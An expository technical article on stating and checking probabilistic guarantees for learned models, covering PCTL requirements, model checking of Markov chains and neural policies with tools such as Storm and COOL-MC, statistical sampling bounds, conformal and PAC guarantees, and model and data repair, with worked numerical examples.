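# Probabilistic guarantees for learned models: stating them, checking them from the parameters, and deciding on repair

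## Learned models, their parameters and requirements with a probability threshold

A probabilistic guarantee for a learned model is a statement that the model has some property with at least a given probability. A model is learned if a fitting procedure set its parameters from data. For example, in *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models*, Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues require that a car coming up behind a slower one eventually change lane or reduce speed with probability above 0.99. They fitted the car's controller to example drives from a simulator. How can we check that this controller meets the requirement?

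A hundred test drives without a failure would be weak evidence that the controller meets the requirement. A controller whose probability of completing a drive without failure is exactly 0.99, which just misses the requirement, would produce the same record more than a third of the time. One can instead calculate the probability from the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside the controller. Their form depends on the kind of model.

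### Two kinds of learned model

The lane-changing controller is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. It is defined by a finite set of states, an initial state, a table of transition probabilities in which every row sums to 1, and labels that mark which states count as, for example, "changed lane". The car's chain has seven states. In the initial state, the car keeps its lane and speed. In the other six, it is moving left, moving right, staying in its lane at the same speed, staying in its lane at reduced speed, established in the left lane after a move, or established in the right lane after a move. The last three states fulfil the requirement.

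The parameters of a Markov chain are its transition probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues estimated theirs by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded drives most probable. For a Markov chain, these values are the observed transition frequencies. For example, if the recorded drives leave the initial state 1,000 times and 250 of those steps lead to the slowed-down state, the parameter for that transition is 0.25.

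With round, invented numbers in place of the fitted ones, the calculation fits on one line. Suppose the controller begins a lane change with probability 0.70 and always completes it, slows down at once with probability 0.25, and stays behind at unchanged speed with probability 0.05. Suppose that in this last case it still slows down later with probability 0.9, and otherwise stays where it is for good. The probability of changing lane or slowing down is then

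$$0.70 + 0.25 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.995,$$

which is enough. Lower the 0.9 to 0.7 and the total drops to 0.985, which isn't. A parameter that matters in one drive out of twenty decides the question. For the chain they had actually fitted, Ghosh and colleagues ran this kind of calculation with PRISM, a program made for the purpose, and found that the chain met the requirement as it stood.

A neural network is a different sort of object, and its parameters are not probabilities. The small networks in Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, show the standard construction. The input is a list of numbers $h_0$, such as positions and speeds. Each hidden layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix, adds a vector, and replaces every negative result by zero:

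$$h_i = \mathrm{relu}(W_i h_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

That last operation is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. The final layer omits it and outputs one number per possible action, and the controller takes the action with the largest number. The entries of the matrices $W_i$ and vectors $b_i$ are the network's weights. Training normally sets them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces an error or raises a reward.

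Weights can encode a rule exactly. Two units can test whether a whole-number input $f$ is at least 3, because $\mathrm{relu}(f-2) - \mathrm{relu}(f-3)$ equals 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. (For $f = 5$ this is $3 - 2$; for $f = 1$ both terms are 0.) One more unit in the next layer can combine several such tests into an "and". Gross uses these constructions to have large language models write a network's weights directly, without training. In a trained network, nobody has arranged the weights to be this easy to read. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) describes a deep network, crudely, as a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a person would hardly ever write. The weights still determine what the network does on every input, so we can calculate with them even when we can't read them as rules.

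### Policies and the chains they induce

A network of this kind always gives the same output for the same input, so the randomness must come from elsewhere, often from the surroundings. A controller in uncertain surroundings is usually described by a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a Markov chain with a choice of action in each state. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is the rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies pick one action for each state, regardless of how the system got there.

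In *Model, Data and Reward Repair*, Ghosh, Jha and colleagues describe a car overtaking a van. There are eleven states, and in nine of them the car can drive on, move left or move right. One state is a collision with the van, and another stands for leaving the road or failing to return to the right lane in time. They inferred a reward function, which scores each state, from an expert's manoeuvre and then computed the best policy for it. In the state just behind the van, this policy drives straight on into the collision, which the expert did not do. A policy learned from good behaviour can therefore contain a bad choice and needs to be checked.

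An MDP is much easier to analyse once the policy is fixed, because no choices remain. Keeping only the transition probabilities for the policy's action in each state gives an ordinary Markov chain, called the induced chain. When the policy is a neural network, its weights determine the action in each state, and the MDP supplies the probabilities of what follows. Changing one weight may leave every selected action, and therefore the induced chain, unchanged, or it may change the selected action in many states at once.

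The tool COOL-MC builds the induced chain starting from the initial state. It runs the network there, adds the states that can follow the chosen action, and repeats this for each new state. It leaves out states that the policy never reaches, which saves a great deal of work. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the method to policies for maintaining a network of bridges, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to policies for treating sepsis. The policy can also be a large language model, as in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), where the check again runs on the induced chain.

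### Why the requirement carries a threshold

In a random environment, there is often no policy that can guarantee the car always gets out from behind the slower one. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, use a children's game to explain the subject. The players roll a die to collect fruit from trees, and a raven advances one step whenever the die shows a raven. In their smallest version there are two kinds of fruit, the die has four equally likely outcomes, and the raven is two steps away. The players lose if the first two rolls both show a raven, which happens with probability 1/16, so no policy can win with probability above 15/16.

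An all-or-nothing requirement also fails to distinguish between the policies that violate it. A policy that wins nine games in ten and one that wins two in ten both violate the requirement that the players always win, and both satisfy the weaker requirement that winning be possible. A probability threshold can separate them. A policy that reaches its goal with probability 0.82, as in an example from Gross, satisfies a requirement of at least 0.8 and violates one of at least 0.9.

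Reinforcement learning can discourage bad outcomes by subtracting from the reward when they occur. Gross objects to relying on this because a penalty only trades collisions off against progress, so a policy can earn a higher total reward while colliding more often than anyone would accept. The requirement "reach the goal without collision with probability at least 0.99" does not allow that trade-off. The threshold needs to be chosen carefully, though. For an MDP, one can calculate the highest probability that any policy attains, and no policy can meet a threshold above it.

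### Calculating and counting

The satisfaction probability, $p$, is the probability that the property holds for a given model, and $t$ is the threshold. Probabilistic model checking uses the model itself to calculate $p$ or to decide whether $p$ is at least $t$. Storm, the program used in several of the studies above, analyzes the whole induced chain and returns $p$ up to a small numerical error.

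For other models the exact value is out of practical reach, and one settles for proved limits on either side of it. A sound bound is a lower or upper limit on $p$ that has a proof behind it. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute such bounds for networks that receive random inputs, where $p$ might be the probability that the output is unsafe. Given bounds $\ell \le p \le u$ and the requirement $p \ge t$, the check has one of three verdicts:

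| Bounds | Verdict | Example with $t = 0.99$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell \ge t$ | satisfied | between 0.992 and 0.997 |
| $u < t$ | violated | between 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $\ell < t \le u$ | inconclusive | between 0.97 and 0.995 |

An inconclusive verdict of this sort can be temporary. Boetius and colleagues split the set of inputs into smaller pieces, on which the bounds are tighter, and try again. "Inconclusive" also has a second meaning. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, check a whole range of parameter values at once, and call the range inconclusive when some values in it satisfy the requirement and others violate it. More computing won't change that verdict, because it correctly describes the range.

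Estimating the satisfaction probability $p$ by counting is called statistical model checking. One runs the model many times, records how often the property held, and puts an interval around that fraction. Since the runs are random, the interval sometimes misses $p$. A confidence level of 0.95 means that, in the long run, at least 95% of repetitions of the whole procedure produce an interval that contains $p$. The confidence level is easy to confuse with the satisfaction probability. In "at least 0.99, with confidence 0.95", the first number is a bound on the probability that the car's drives satisfy the property, and the second describes the reliability of the sampling procedure. A proved bound needs no confidence level.

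The number of runs grows quickly as the margin narrows. A classical bound, which Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, attribute to Okamoto, puts an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of $p$ at confidence level $1-\delta$ after

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. In the invented example above, $p$ was 0.995 and the threshold 0.99. An error of at most 0.005, the whole distance between them, at confidence level 0.95 takes about 74,000 runs by this formula. Budde and colleagues recommend another method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, that gets by with fewer.

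They also found that many tools use intervals that are wrong more often than the stated confidence level allows. One is the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, which does badly near probability 1, where safety requirements usually set their thresholds. If $p$ is 0.98, for example, 50 runs will all succeed about 36% of the time. The textbook interval then shrinks to the single point 1, which wrongly implies that failure is impossible.

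Counting simulated runs can still be a good substitute for calculating on the whole chain. The calculation has to deal with every reachable state, and realistic models can have far too many, while a simulation needs to hold only the current run in memory. Budde and colleagues note that sampling easily beats exhaustive calculation in tool competitions that accept statistical answers.

Both methods give an answer about the model, and whether that answer holds for a real car depends on the parameters. Jansen and colleagues say that the usual assumption, that all probabilities are known precisely, is often too strong. Wing argues that the statement to be proved should include the assumptions about the data under which the model has the property. A guarantee for the lane-changing controller needs to include these assumptions because its transition probabilities came from simulated drives.

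### From a verdict to a repair

One first trains a model without regard to the requirement, then checks it and accepts it if the verdict is "satisfied". If the verdict is inconclusive, one needs tighter bounds or more runs. If the model violates the requirement, one can change the parameters as little as possible (model repair), or change the training data as little as possible and retrain (data repair). Wing adds the option of amending the requirement. One then checks again, because a change that improves the model by one measure can make it worse by another. In one of Gross's runs, corrections based on a set of optimal actions raised the network's agreement with those actions to 98.4% but made it violate the safety requirement it had previously met. The next check detected the violation, and after one more round of edits the network met the requirement again.

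In 1994, Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a precise language for requirements such as the one on the lane-changing car. Programs that check PCTL formulas followed, but users still had to work out what to do about a violation. In 2011, *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems*, by Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, turned repair into the mathematical problem of finding the smallest change to the transition probabilities, in the states one can control, that makes the requirement hold. One of its examples is a procedure that simulates a die by tossing a fair coin. Each face comes up with probability 1/6, but the requirement allows the face "one" a probability of at most 1/8, so the repair consists of working out how far to bias the coin at each toss.

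Their larger cases were a protocol for assigning internet addresses and an attack on the internet's name system, neither of them learned from data. Ghosh and colleagues applied the idea to learned models, which can be repaired by changing either the parameters directly or the data they are learned from. Their 2018 paper with Susmit Jha extended both repairs to MDPs and added one for the reward function, which they used to steer the overtaking car around the van.

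## What the probability is taken over

"The network is right with probability 0.9" can mean that it gives the right answer on 90% of inputs. If the weights are random, it can also mean that 90% of networks are right on every input. A model can satisfy one meaning and completely fail the other, so a requirement has to specify what is random. The usual choices are the runs of a system, the inputs, the weights, random draws inside the model, and the training data.

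### Runs of a system

The lane-changing requirement is about runs. Ghosh and colleagues wrote it in PCTL, which has two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false in a state of the model. It combines labels such as "collision" with "and", "or" and "not", and it can contain expressions of the form

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\sim b}(\psi), \qquad \sim\ \in \{<, \le, >, \ge\}, \quad 0 \le b \le 1.$$

Here $\psi$ is a path formula, which is true or false of a whole run. Path formulas are built from state formulas $\Phi$ as follows:

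| Path formula | Name | True of a run if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $X\,\Phi$ | next | $\Phi$ holds in the next state |
| $\Phi_1\,U^{\le h}\,\Phi_2$ | bounded until | $\Phi_2$ holds after at most $h$ steps, and $\Phi_1$ holds in every state before that |
| $\Phi_1\,U\,\Phi_2$ | until | the same, with no limit on the number of steps |
| $F\,\Phi$ | eventually | $\Phi$ holds at some point (short for $\text{true}\,U\,\Phi$) |

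On a Markov chain, add up the probability of all runs that start in state $s$ and make $\psi$ true. If the total $p$ satisfies $p \sim b$, then $s$ satisfies the formula. The chain satisfies it if the initial state does. The lane-changing requirement is

$$\Pr\nolimits_{>0.99}[F(\text{changedLane} \lor \text{reducedSpeed})],$$

and "reach the goal without collision with probability at least 0.99" becomes $\Pr_{\ge 0.99}[\neg\text{collision}\ U\ \text{goal}]$.

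"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a car that follows the slower one closely for an hour and then brakes counts as a success. The invented controller in the previous section met the requirement with probability 0.995. If a lane change takes two steps and the late braking always takes longer, then with $F^{\le 2}$ in place of $F$, only the lane changes (0.70) and the immediate braking (0.25) count. The probability drops to 0.95, and the same controller fails the requirement. Ghosh and colleagues remark that a real controller would need the bounded operators.

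The position of the $\Pr$ matters as much as the number attached to it. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extended FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English into logical formulas. One of their requirements comes from a study of autonomous aircraft: during take-off, whenever there is an incursion, the system shall detect it at the next time point with probability above 0.99. Write $G$ for "always" and leave out the take-off condition. Two candidate formulas are

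$$\Pr\nolimits_{\ge 1}\big[G(\text{incursion} \Rightarrow \Pr\nolimits_{>0.99}[X\,\text{detected}])\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\nolimits_{>0.99}\big[G(\text{incursion} \Rightarrow X\,\text{detected})\big].$$

Suppose that an incursion happens in one take-off out of 200 and that the detector never works. The right-hand formula still holds, with probability 0.995, because most take-offs give the detector nothing to detect. Mavridou and colleagues call this vacuous satisfaction, and it is one reason why their tool attaches the probability to the response alone, as on the left. (The right-hand formula also falls outside PCTL, since it puts $X$ directly under $G$. It belongs to an extension, PCTL*, which allows such nesting.)

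The left-hand formula also has a gap, because it limits the probability of failure at each incursion but not over a run with many incursions. If the detector misses each incursion independently with probability just under 0.01, a run with 100 incursions contains at least one miss about 63% of the time. Neither formula implies the other, so someone has to decide whether to take the probability per incursion or per run.

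Even a guarantee that holds with probability 1 is weaker than one that holds on every run. A fair coin tossed forever eventually shows heads with probability 1, but all tails is still one of the possible runs.

### Inputs

A trained network with fixed weights has no runs of its own. One can still ask how often it behaves well when its input $x$ comes from a known distribution:

$$\mathbb{P}_x[\,g(x, \mathrm{net}(x)) \ge 0\,] \ge p.$$

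The property is encoded by a function $g$, which is non-negative where the output is acceptable and negative elsewhere. For example, a network that advises pilots might have to give safe advice with at least 99% probability over a stated distribution of encounters.

Some properties compare several probabilities. Boetius and colleagues therefore use the general form

$$f(p_1, \dots, p_v) \ge 0, \qquad p_i = \mathbb{P}_{x^{(i)}}[\,g_i(x^{(i)}, \mathrm{net}(x^{(i)})) \ge 0\,].$$

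Their main example is demographic parity, a fairness criterion for decisions such as hiring. It requires that the rate of "yes" decisions for a disadvantaged group be at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the rate for the advantaged group, commonly with $\gamma = 0.8$. Let $p_1$ be the probability that an applicant is disadvantaged and gets a yes, $p_2$ the probability that an applicant is disadvantaged, and $p_3$ and $p_4$ the same two for the advantaged group. The two rates are $p_1/p_2$ and $p_3/p_4$, so the requirement is

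$$f(p_1,p_2,p_3,p_4) = \frac{p_1\,p_4}{p_2\,p_3} - 0.8 \ge 0.$$

If 40% of applicants are disadvantaged and 30% of them get a yes, compared with 40% of the others, then $p_1 = 0.12$, $p_2 = 0.4$, $p_3 = 0.24$ and $p_4 = 0.6$. The ratio is 0.75, so the network fails. The "and" in $p_1$ is expressed by making $g_1$ the minimum of two numbers. One is non-negative if the network decides yes, and the other is non-negative if the applicant is disadvantaged.

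All four probabilities depend on the assumed population of applicants, so a change in who applies can turn a satisfied requirement into a violated one even if the weights stay the same. Requiring the same decision for any two people who differ only in the protected attribute needs no distribution, but, as Boetius and colleagues point out, a network meets this rule trivially if it never receives the attribute. Decisions made without the attribute can still be unfair. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), for example, a straight line predicts job applicants' aptitude from résumé quality, without knowing their group. Over 10,000 simulated training sets, the lines overrated one group relative to the other by 0.67 on average, with aptitudes mostly between −3 and 3.

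### Weights

In a Bayesian neural network the weights are random. Training starts from a prior distribution over weights and uses the data to turn it into a posterior distribution, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define the probability of safety for a set $T$ of inputs and a set $S$ of acceptable outputs as

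$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \mathrm{Prob}_{w}\big(\forall x \in T:\ f^{w}(x) \in S \,\big|\, \mathcal{D}\big),$$

where $f^w$ is the network with weights $w$ and $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. In their small regression example, the data scatter around the curve $y = x^3$. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is then the probability that a network drawn from the posterior keeps its output between −5 and 5 for every input between −0.2 and 0.2.

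This definition assumes no distribution of inputs. $T$ is typically a small region around one known input, and the question is whether an attacker who may choose any point in the region can push the output out of $S$. The probability is taken over the posterior instead, which depends on the prior. For neural networks, the posterior has no exact formula, so Wicker and colleagues use a Gaussian approximation, and their $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability under that approximation.

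### Random draws inside the model

Some networks have fixed weights but draw random numbers while they compute an answer. The output is then $f(x,z)$, where $x$ is the input and $z$ the random draw, often from a normal distribution. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, require for such models that

$$\mathbb{P}_z\big(c^{\top} f(x,z) + d \ge 0\big) \le \epsilon \qquad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

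The vector $c$ and the number $d$ define the bad event inside the brackets. For suitable $c$ and $d$, the condition means that at every input in $\mathcal{X}$ the prediction reaches a fixed upper limit in at most 1% of draws.

Dvijotham and colleagues take the worst case over the inputs $x$ and use a probability only for $z$. A normally distributed $z$ can take any value, and many networks output garbage when it is extreme, so a requirement that covered every draw would fail because of events that practically never happen. They keep the worst case over $x$ because nobody may know how often each input will occur.

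Language models fit this pattern, since they normally sample each piece of text from a computed distribution. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) defines $R(x)$ as the probability that the model's answer to a fixed question $x$ is invalid, for example because it states a falsehood. It requires $R(x) \le \epsilon(x)$, where the limit $\epsilon(x)$ can differ between questions.

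If a filter withholds some answers, the probability that matters to the user is the one taken over the answers that pass. In an example from Mohandas, a model gives invalid answers with probability 0.1, and its confidence is the same for valid and invalid answers. Filtering by confidence doesn't help here, because 10% of the answers that pass are still invalid.

### Training data

The training data are usually a random sample too, and a different sample would have produced a different model. A guarantee about the training procedure takes the form

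$$\Pr\nolimits_D\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $a$ is the procedure, $D$ the data it receives and $a(D)$ the model it returns. Here $g$ is positive for a model that violates the requirement. For instance, with probability at least 0.95 over the choice of training drives, the procedure returns a controller that meets the lane-changing requirement.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* distinguishes the probability that a training procedure returns an unsafe model from the probability that one particular model misbehaves. Once the weights are fixed, the model either meets its requirement or doesn't, so "this model is compliant with probability 0.95" is not meaningful if only the data are random. The 0.95 applies to the procedure and must account for all of it, including any selection among candidates. Suppose we declare each candidate safe whenever the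 data support this at level $1-\delta$, and then pick the best of those declared safe. The probability of picking an unsafe one can be as large as $\delta$ times the number of candidates, so twenty candidates at $\delta = 0.05$ leave no guarantee.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same form to language models. Its $g$ is the average harm of the responses, over prompts and random draws, minus a tolerance. The only probability in this requirement is over the data. The requirement does not limit how often serious harm occurs, because the average can be low while a few responses are very harmful. A second learned model supplies the harm scores, so the guarantee is only as good as those scores.

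Their procedure may also return no model, which counts as safe. This is sensible, but it means the guarantee limits how often the procedure returns an unsafe model across all runs, not the share of returned models that are unsafe. A procedure that returned nothing 95% of the time and an unsafe model otherwise would satisfy the formula with $\delta = 0.05$, even though every model it returned was unsafe.

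### "For every" and "with probability" in different orders

$P_{\text{safe}}$ has "for every input" inside the probability, while Dvijotham and colleagues put it outside. To see how much this can matter, suppose that ten weight settings are equally likely and that the inputs fall into ten equally likely groups. The network with the first setting fails only on the first group, the network with the second setting only on the second group, and so on.

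For any given input, nine of the ten networks are correct, so a randomly drawn network is correct with probability 0.9. Each network is correct on nine of the ten groups, or 90% of inputs, but none is correct on every input, so $P_{\text{safe}} = 0$.

The per-input number would be the same if one of the ten networks failed everywhere and the other nine never failed:

| | Each network fails on its own tenth | One network fails everywhere |
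| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability over weights that a given input is handled correctly | 0.9 for every input | 0.9 for every input |
| Share of inputs that a given network handles correctly | 0.9 for every network | 1 for nine networks, 0 for one |
| $P_{\text{safe}}$ over all inputs | 0 | 0.9 |

Wicker and colleagues state the general relation:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) \le \inf_{x \in T} \mathrm{Prob}_{w}\big(f^{w}(x) \in S\big).$$

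The inequality holds because a network that is safe on all of $T$ is safe on each $x$ in $T$, so the left-hand event can't be more probable than any of the right-hand ones. There is no useful inequality in the other direction. With a thousand networks, each failing on a different thousandth of the inputs, the per-input probability is 0.999 but $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.

The order corresponds to whether an attacker chooses the input before or after the weights are drawn. Against the ten networks, an attacker who has to choose before the draw succeeds one time in ten, while one who sees the drawn weights first always succeeds. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the right measure for a single network that is drawn once and then deployed. It would be too harsh for a system that lets all ten networks vote, because nine of them are right on every input, so the majority is always right.

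A requirement can also replace "for every input" with an average over inputs, which is weaker again. This distinction is central to the literature on conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set $C(X)$ of possible answers for an input $X$ and guarantees how often the set contains the true answer $Y$. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts the standard guarantee, $\mathbb{P}(Y \in C(X)) = 1-\alpha$, with the stronger requirement that the probability be $1-\alpha$ for each value of $X$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the standard guarantee allows the sets to miss the true answer every time on one tenth of inputs, as long as they always contain it on the rest.

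If each of two requirements holds with probability at least 0.95, the probability that both hold may be as low as 0.90. A 0.95 guarantee for the pair has to be stated as a bound on the probability that both hold.

### Two probabilities in one statement

A formula separates the two numbers in "with confidence 95%, the satisfaction probability is at least 0.99". For a model $M_D$ trained on random data $D$, with satisfaction probability $p(M_D)$, the formula is

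$$\Pr\nolimits_{D}\big(p(M_D) \ge 0.99\big) \ge 0.95.$$

The inner probability $p$ is taken over runs or inputs, and the outer probability is taken over data sets. If the model was fixed before anyone collected the test data, $p$ is a constant and only the computed lower bound $\ell(D)$ is random. The statement is then $\Pr_D(\ell(D) \le p) \ge 0.95$, and the observed data gave $\ell(D) = 0.99$.

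Guarantees with this double structure are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, as *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) explains for prediction sets. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines* (Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues, 2025) gives one for an automated lane-keeping system, with a probability that the system stays safe for $n$ time steps and a confidence in that probability.

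Multiplying the two numbers gives $0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.94$, a correct lower bound on the probability that a model learned from a fresh data set succeeds on a fresh run. But the original statement can't be recovered from this product. If every possible data set led to a model with satisfaction probability 0.94, the combined probability would also be about 0.94, yet no model would reach 0.99.

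A higher merged probability doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that 90% of data sets lead to a perfect model and the rest to a model with $p = 0.9$. The merged probability is 0.99, yet one model in ten falls well short of that. Markov's inequality lets us convert a merged probability back into a bound on $p$ and a confidence. To conclude that $p \ge 0.99$ with confidence 0.95, we need a merged failure probability of at most $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$, twenty times smaller than the failure probability we want for the model. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) uses Markov's inequality and a related one in this way to get from coverage on average to coverage for individual inputs.

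The usual guarantee of conformal prediction is a merged one. *TRAQ* (2023), which applies the method to question answering, compares it with the nested version and notes that the merged guarantee may fail for the particular calibration set in use (the labelled examples that determine how large the answer sets are). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a common setting in which the coverage for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution. In that setting, with 99 calibration examples and a guaranteed level of 0.9, coverage falls below 0.9 for nearly half of calibration sets. Most of the shortfalls are small, and they shrink with more calibration data.

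Merging can be a deliberate choice. Belzner and Gabor (2017), in *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty*, consider a robot whose moves fail with an unknown probability $\theta$, which it has to learn from a few observations. They define "subjective satisfaction" as the average

$$p_{\text{sat}} = \int P(\text{sat} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $P(\theta)$ describes what the robot has learned about $\theta$. They require $p_{\text{sat}} \ge 0.9$ with confidence 0.95. These look like the two numbers of a PAC statement, but the 0.95 covers only the error from estimating the integral by simulation. Doubt about $\theta$ is already inside $p_{\text{sat}}$. If a plan always works under a hypothesis with probability 0.9 and works half the time under the alternative, $p_{\text{sat}}$ is 0.95 and the plan passes. More simulation will push the confidence towards 1, while the one-in-ten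 chance that the plan works only half the time remains.

For a single run, the merged number gives the right odds. In Belzner and Gabor's toy experiment, it also worked better than ignoring the uncertainty about $\theta$. When they used the observed failure frequency as $\theta$, their method wrongly accepted plans more often than the permitted 5%. The merged number is a poor guide for a controller that will run in thousands of cars, because all the cars share the same true $\theta$ and will do well or badly together. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which high-probability guarantees are more conservative and protect against bad cases, while guarantees on the expected value are tighter on average and permit occasional violations.

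### What a complete requirement names

A complete requirement names the property, the source of randomness, the threshold, whether the inequality is strict, and a confidence level if data are used. The format of Mavridou and colleagues has fields for the property and its timing, and one for the threshold and inequality sign. It doesn't need a field for the source of randomness, because its formulas always refer to runs. It also has no field for confidence, so users would have to add one for a model estimated from data.

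Whether the inequality is strict can decide whether a model satisfies a requirement. A chain with satisfaction probability exactly 0.99 violates the lane-changing requirement, which has ">", but would satisfy it with "≥". The difference is larger at the ends of the scale. For example, $\Pr_{>0}(\psi)$ requires $\psi$ to have positive probability, while $\Pr_{\ge 0}(\psi)$ is true of every model.

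Whether the inequality inside the probability is strict also matters. Dvijotham and colleagues want a model's predictions to increase with the input, and write this as $\mathbb{P}_z(f(x_1,z) - f(x_2,z) \ge 0) \le \epsilon$ for all $x_1 \le x_2$. When $x_1 = x_2$, the difference is always 0, so the probability is 1 and no model can satisfy the condition as written. Replacing the inner "≥" with ">" gives the condition they intended.

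## Computing the probability in a Markov model, for one set of parameters or a whole region

Solving a system of linear equations gives the probability that a finite Markov chain with known transition probabilities satisfies a requirement. Jansen and colleagues use a small chain with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, to show how this works and what changes when the parameters are unknown. The chain could describe a robot arm that has to pick up a part and put it in place. In state $s_1$, the arm tries to pick up the part. It succeeds with probability $x$ and moves to $s_2$; otherwise it breaks the part and ends in $s_0$. In $s_2$, it puts the part in place with probability $1-y$, reaching the goal $s_3$, or drops it undamaged with probability $y$ and returns to $s_1$. The requirement is to reach $s_3$ with probability at least 0.75.

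### One equation per state

Let $p_i$ be the probability of eventually reaching the goal from $s_i$. Then

$$p_3 = 1, \qquad p_0 = 0, \qquad p_1 = x\,p_2, \qquad p_2 = y\,p_1 + (1-y).$$

The last two equations are cases of a general rule: the probability in a state is the average of the probabilities in its successors, weighted by the transition probabilities,

$$p_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,p_{s'}.$$

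The equation $p_0 = 0$ needs a separate argument. State $s_0$ leads only to itself, so the general rule would give $p_0 = p_0$, which holds for any number. A model checker therefore first searches the graph for states with no path to the goal and sets their probabilities to 0, so that the system has exactly one solution.

For $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.5$, substituting the last equation into the one before it gives $p_1 = 0.45\,p_1 + 0.45$, so $p_1 = 0.45/0.55 \approx 0.818$ and the arm meets the requirement. For $x = 0.8$ and the same $y$, $p_1 = 0.4/0.6 \approx 0.667$, so the arm doesn't meet it.

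Other PCTL formulas need small changes. For "reach the goal without collision", collision states get probability 0, even if a path leads from them to the goal. For a deadline of $h$ steps, one sets the initial values to 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, then applies the equations $h$ times instead of solving them. The arm with $x = 0.9$ finishes within two steps with probability 0.45 and within four with probability 0.6525, so it fails the requirement if the deadline is four steps. For nested $\Pr$ operators, one evaluates the inner formula first and uses the result as a label.

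If the model is an MDP and nobody has chosen a policy, each equation takes the maximum (or minimum) over the available actions. In *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) recall the classical results that some policy that always takes the same action in a given state attains the maximum, and that the maximum can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the MDP.

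Model checkers usually solve the equations in floating-point arithmetic, so numerical error can change the result of the check when $p$ is very close to the threshold. Gross checked whether policies reach the best possible probability, and set each threshold $10^{-4}$ below that probability to allow for the error.

### Neural policies and the number of states

A neural policy needs no new mathematics once COOL-MC has built its induced chain, since Storm then solves the same equations as for any other chain. The method works for any network architecture, because it uses only the network's output in each reachable state. The limit is the number of those states. *COOL-MC*, the 2022 paper that introduced the tool, gives measurements from a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

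| Task | States in the MDP | States in the induced chain | Transitions in the chain | Building | Checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 507 | 5 s | under 1 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10×10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision avoidance, 11×11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| Collision avoidance, 12×12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 89 million | 6,619 s | failed |

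The policy visits only a small part of the MDP in the taxi task, but nearly all of it in collision avoidance, where two obstacles move at random. The agent and each obstacle can be on any square of the 10×10 grid, which gives $100^3$, or 1 million, combinations. A third obstacle would raise this to 100 million. Fixing the policy still helped in collision avoidance. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP, which has 119 million transitions, but the induced chain has a quarter as many and fit in memory.

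Building the chain, which requires one query to the network per state, takes most of the time. Gross's 2026 experiments use at most 16,496 states, well within these limits.

The equations give a probability for every state in the chain, which helps locate a weakness. In *COOL-MC*, an agent crosses a frozen lake where the ice often pushes it sideways. Under one policy, it falls into the water with probability 0.18. The agent is completely safe up to one particular square, but if it slips from there to the neighbouring square, its probability of reaching the goal drops to 0.76.

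Writing a requirement in PCTL also takes labels for the states, but an MDP learned from records may have only numbered states. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* describes how the tool turns each state number back into the observation it stands for and then applies labelling rules written by the user, so the user doesn't have to go through hundreds of states by hand.

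The result applies to the policy only in the states of the induced chain. Gross checked six taxi networks, with weights written by language models, that all complete two jobs with probability 1. When the task was extended to three jobs, four still succeeded with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. Those two failed after the second job, where the original chain had ended. If a network selects an unavailable action, COOL-MC takes the first available one in alphabetical order, so the guarantee holds for the network together with this rule.

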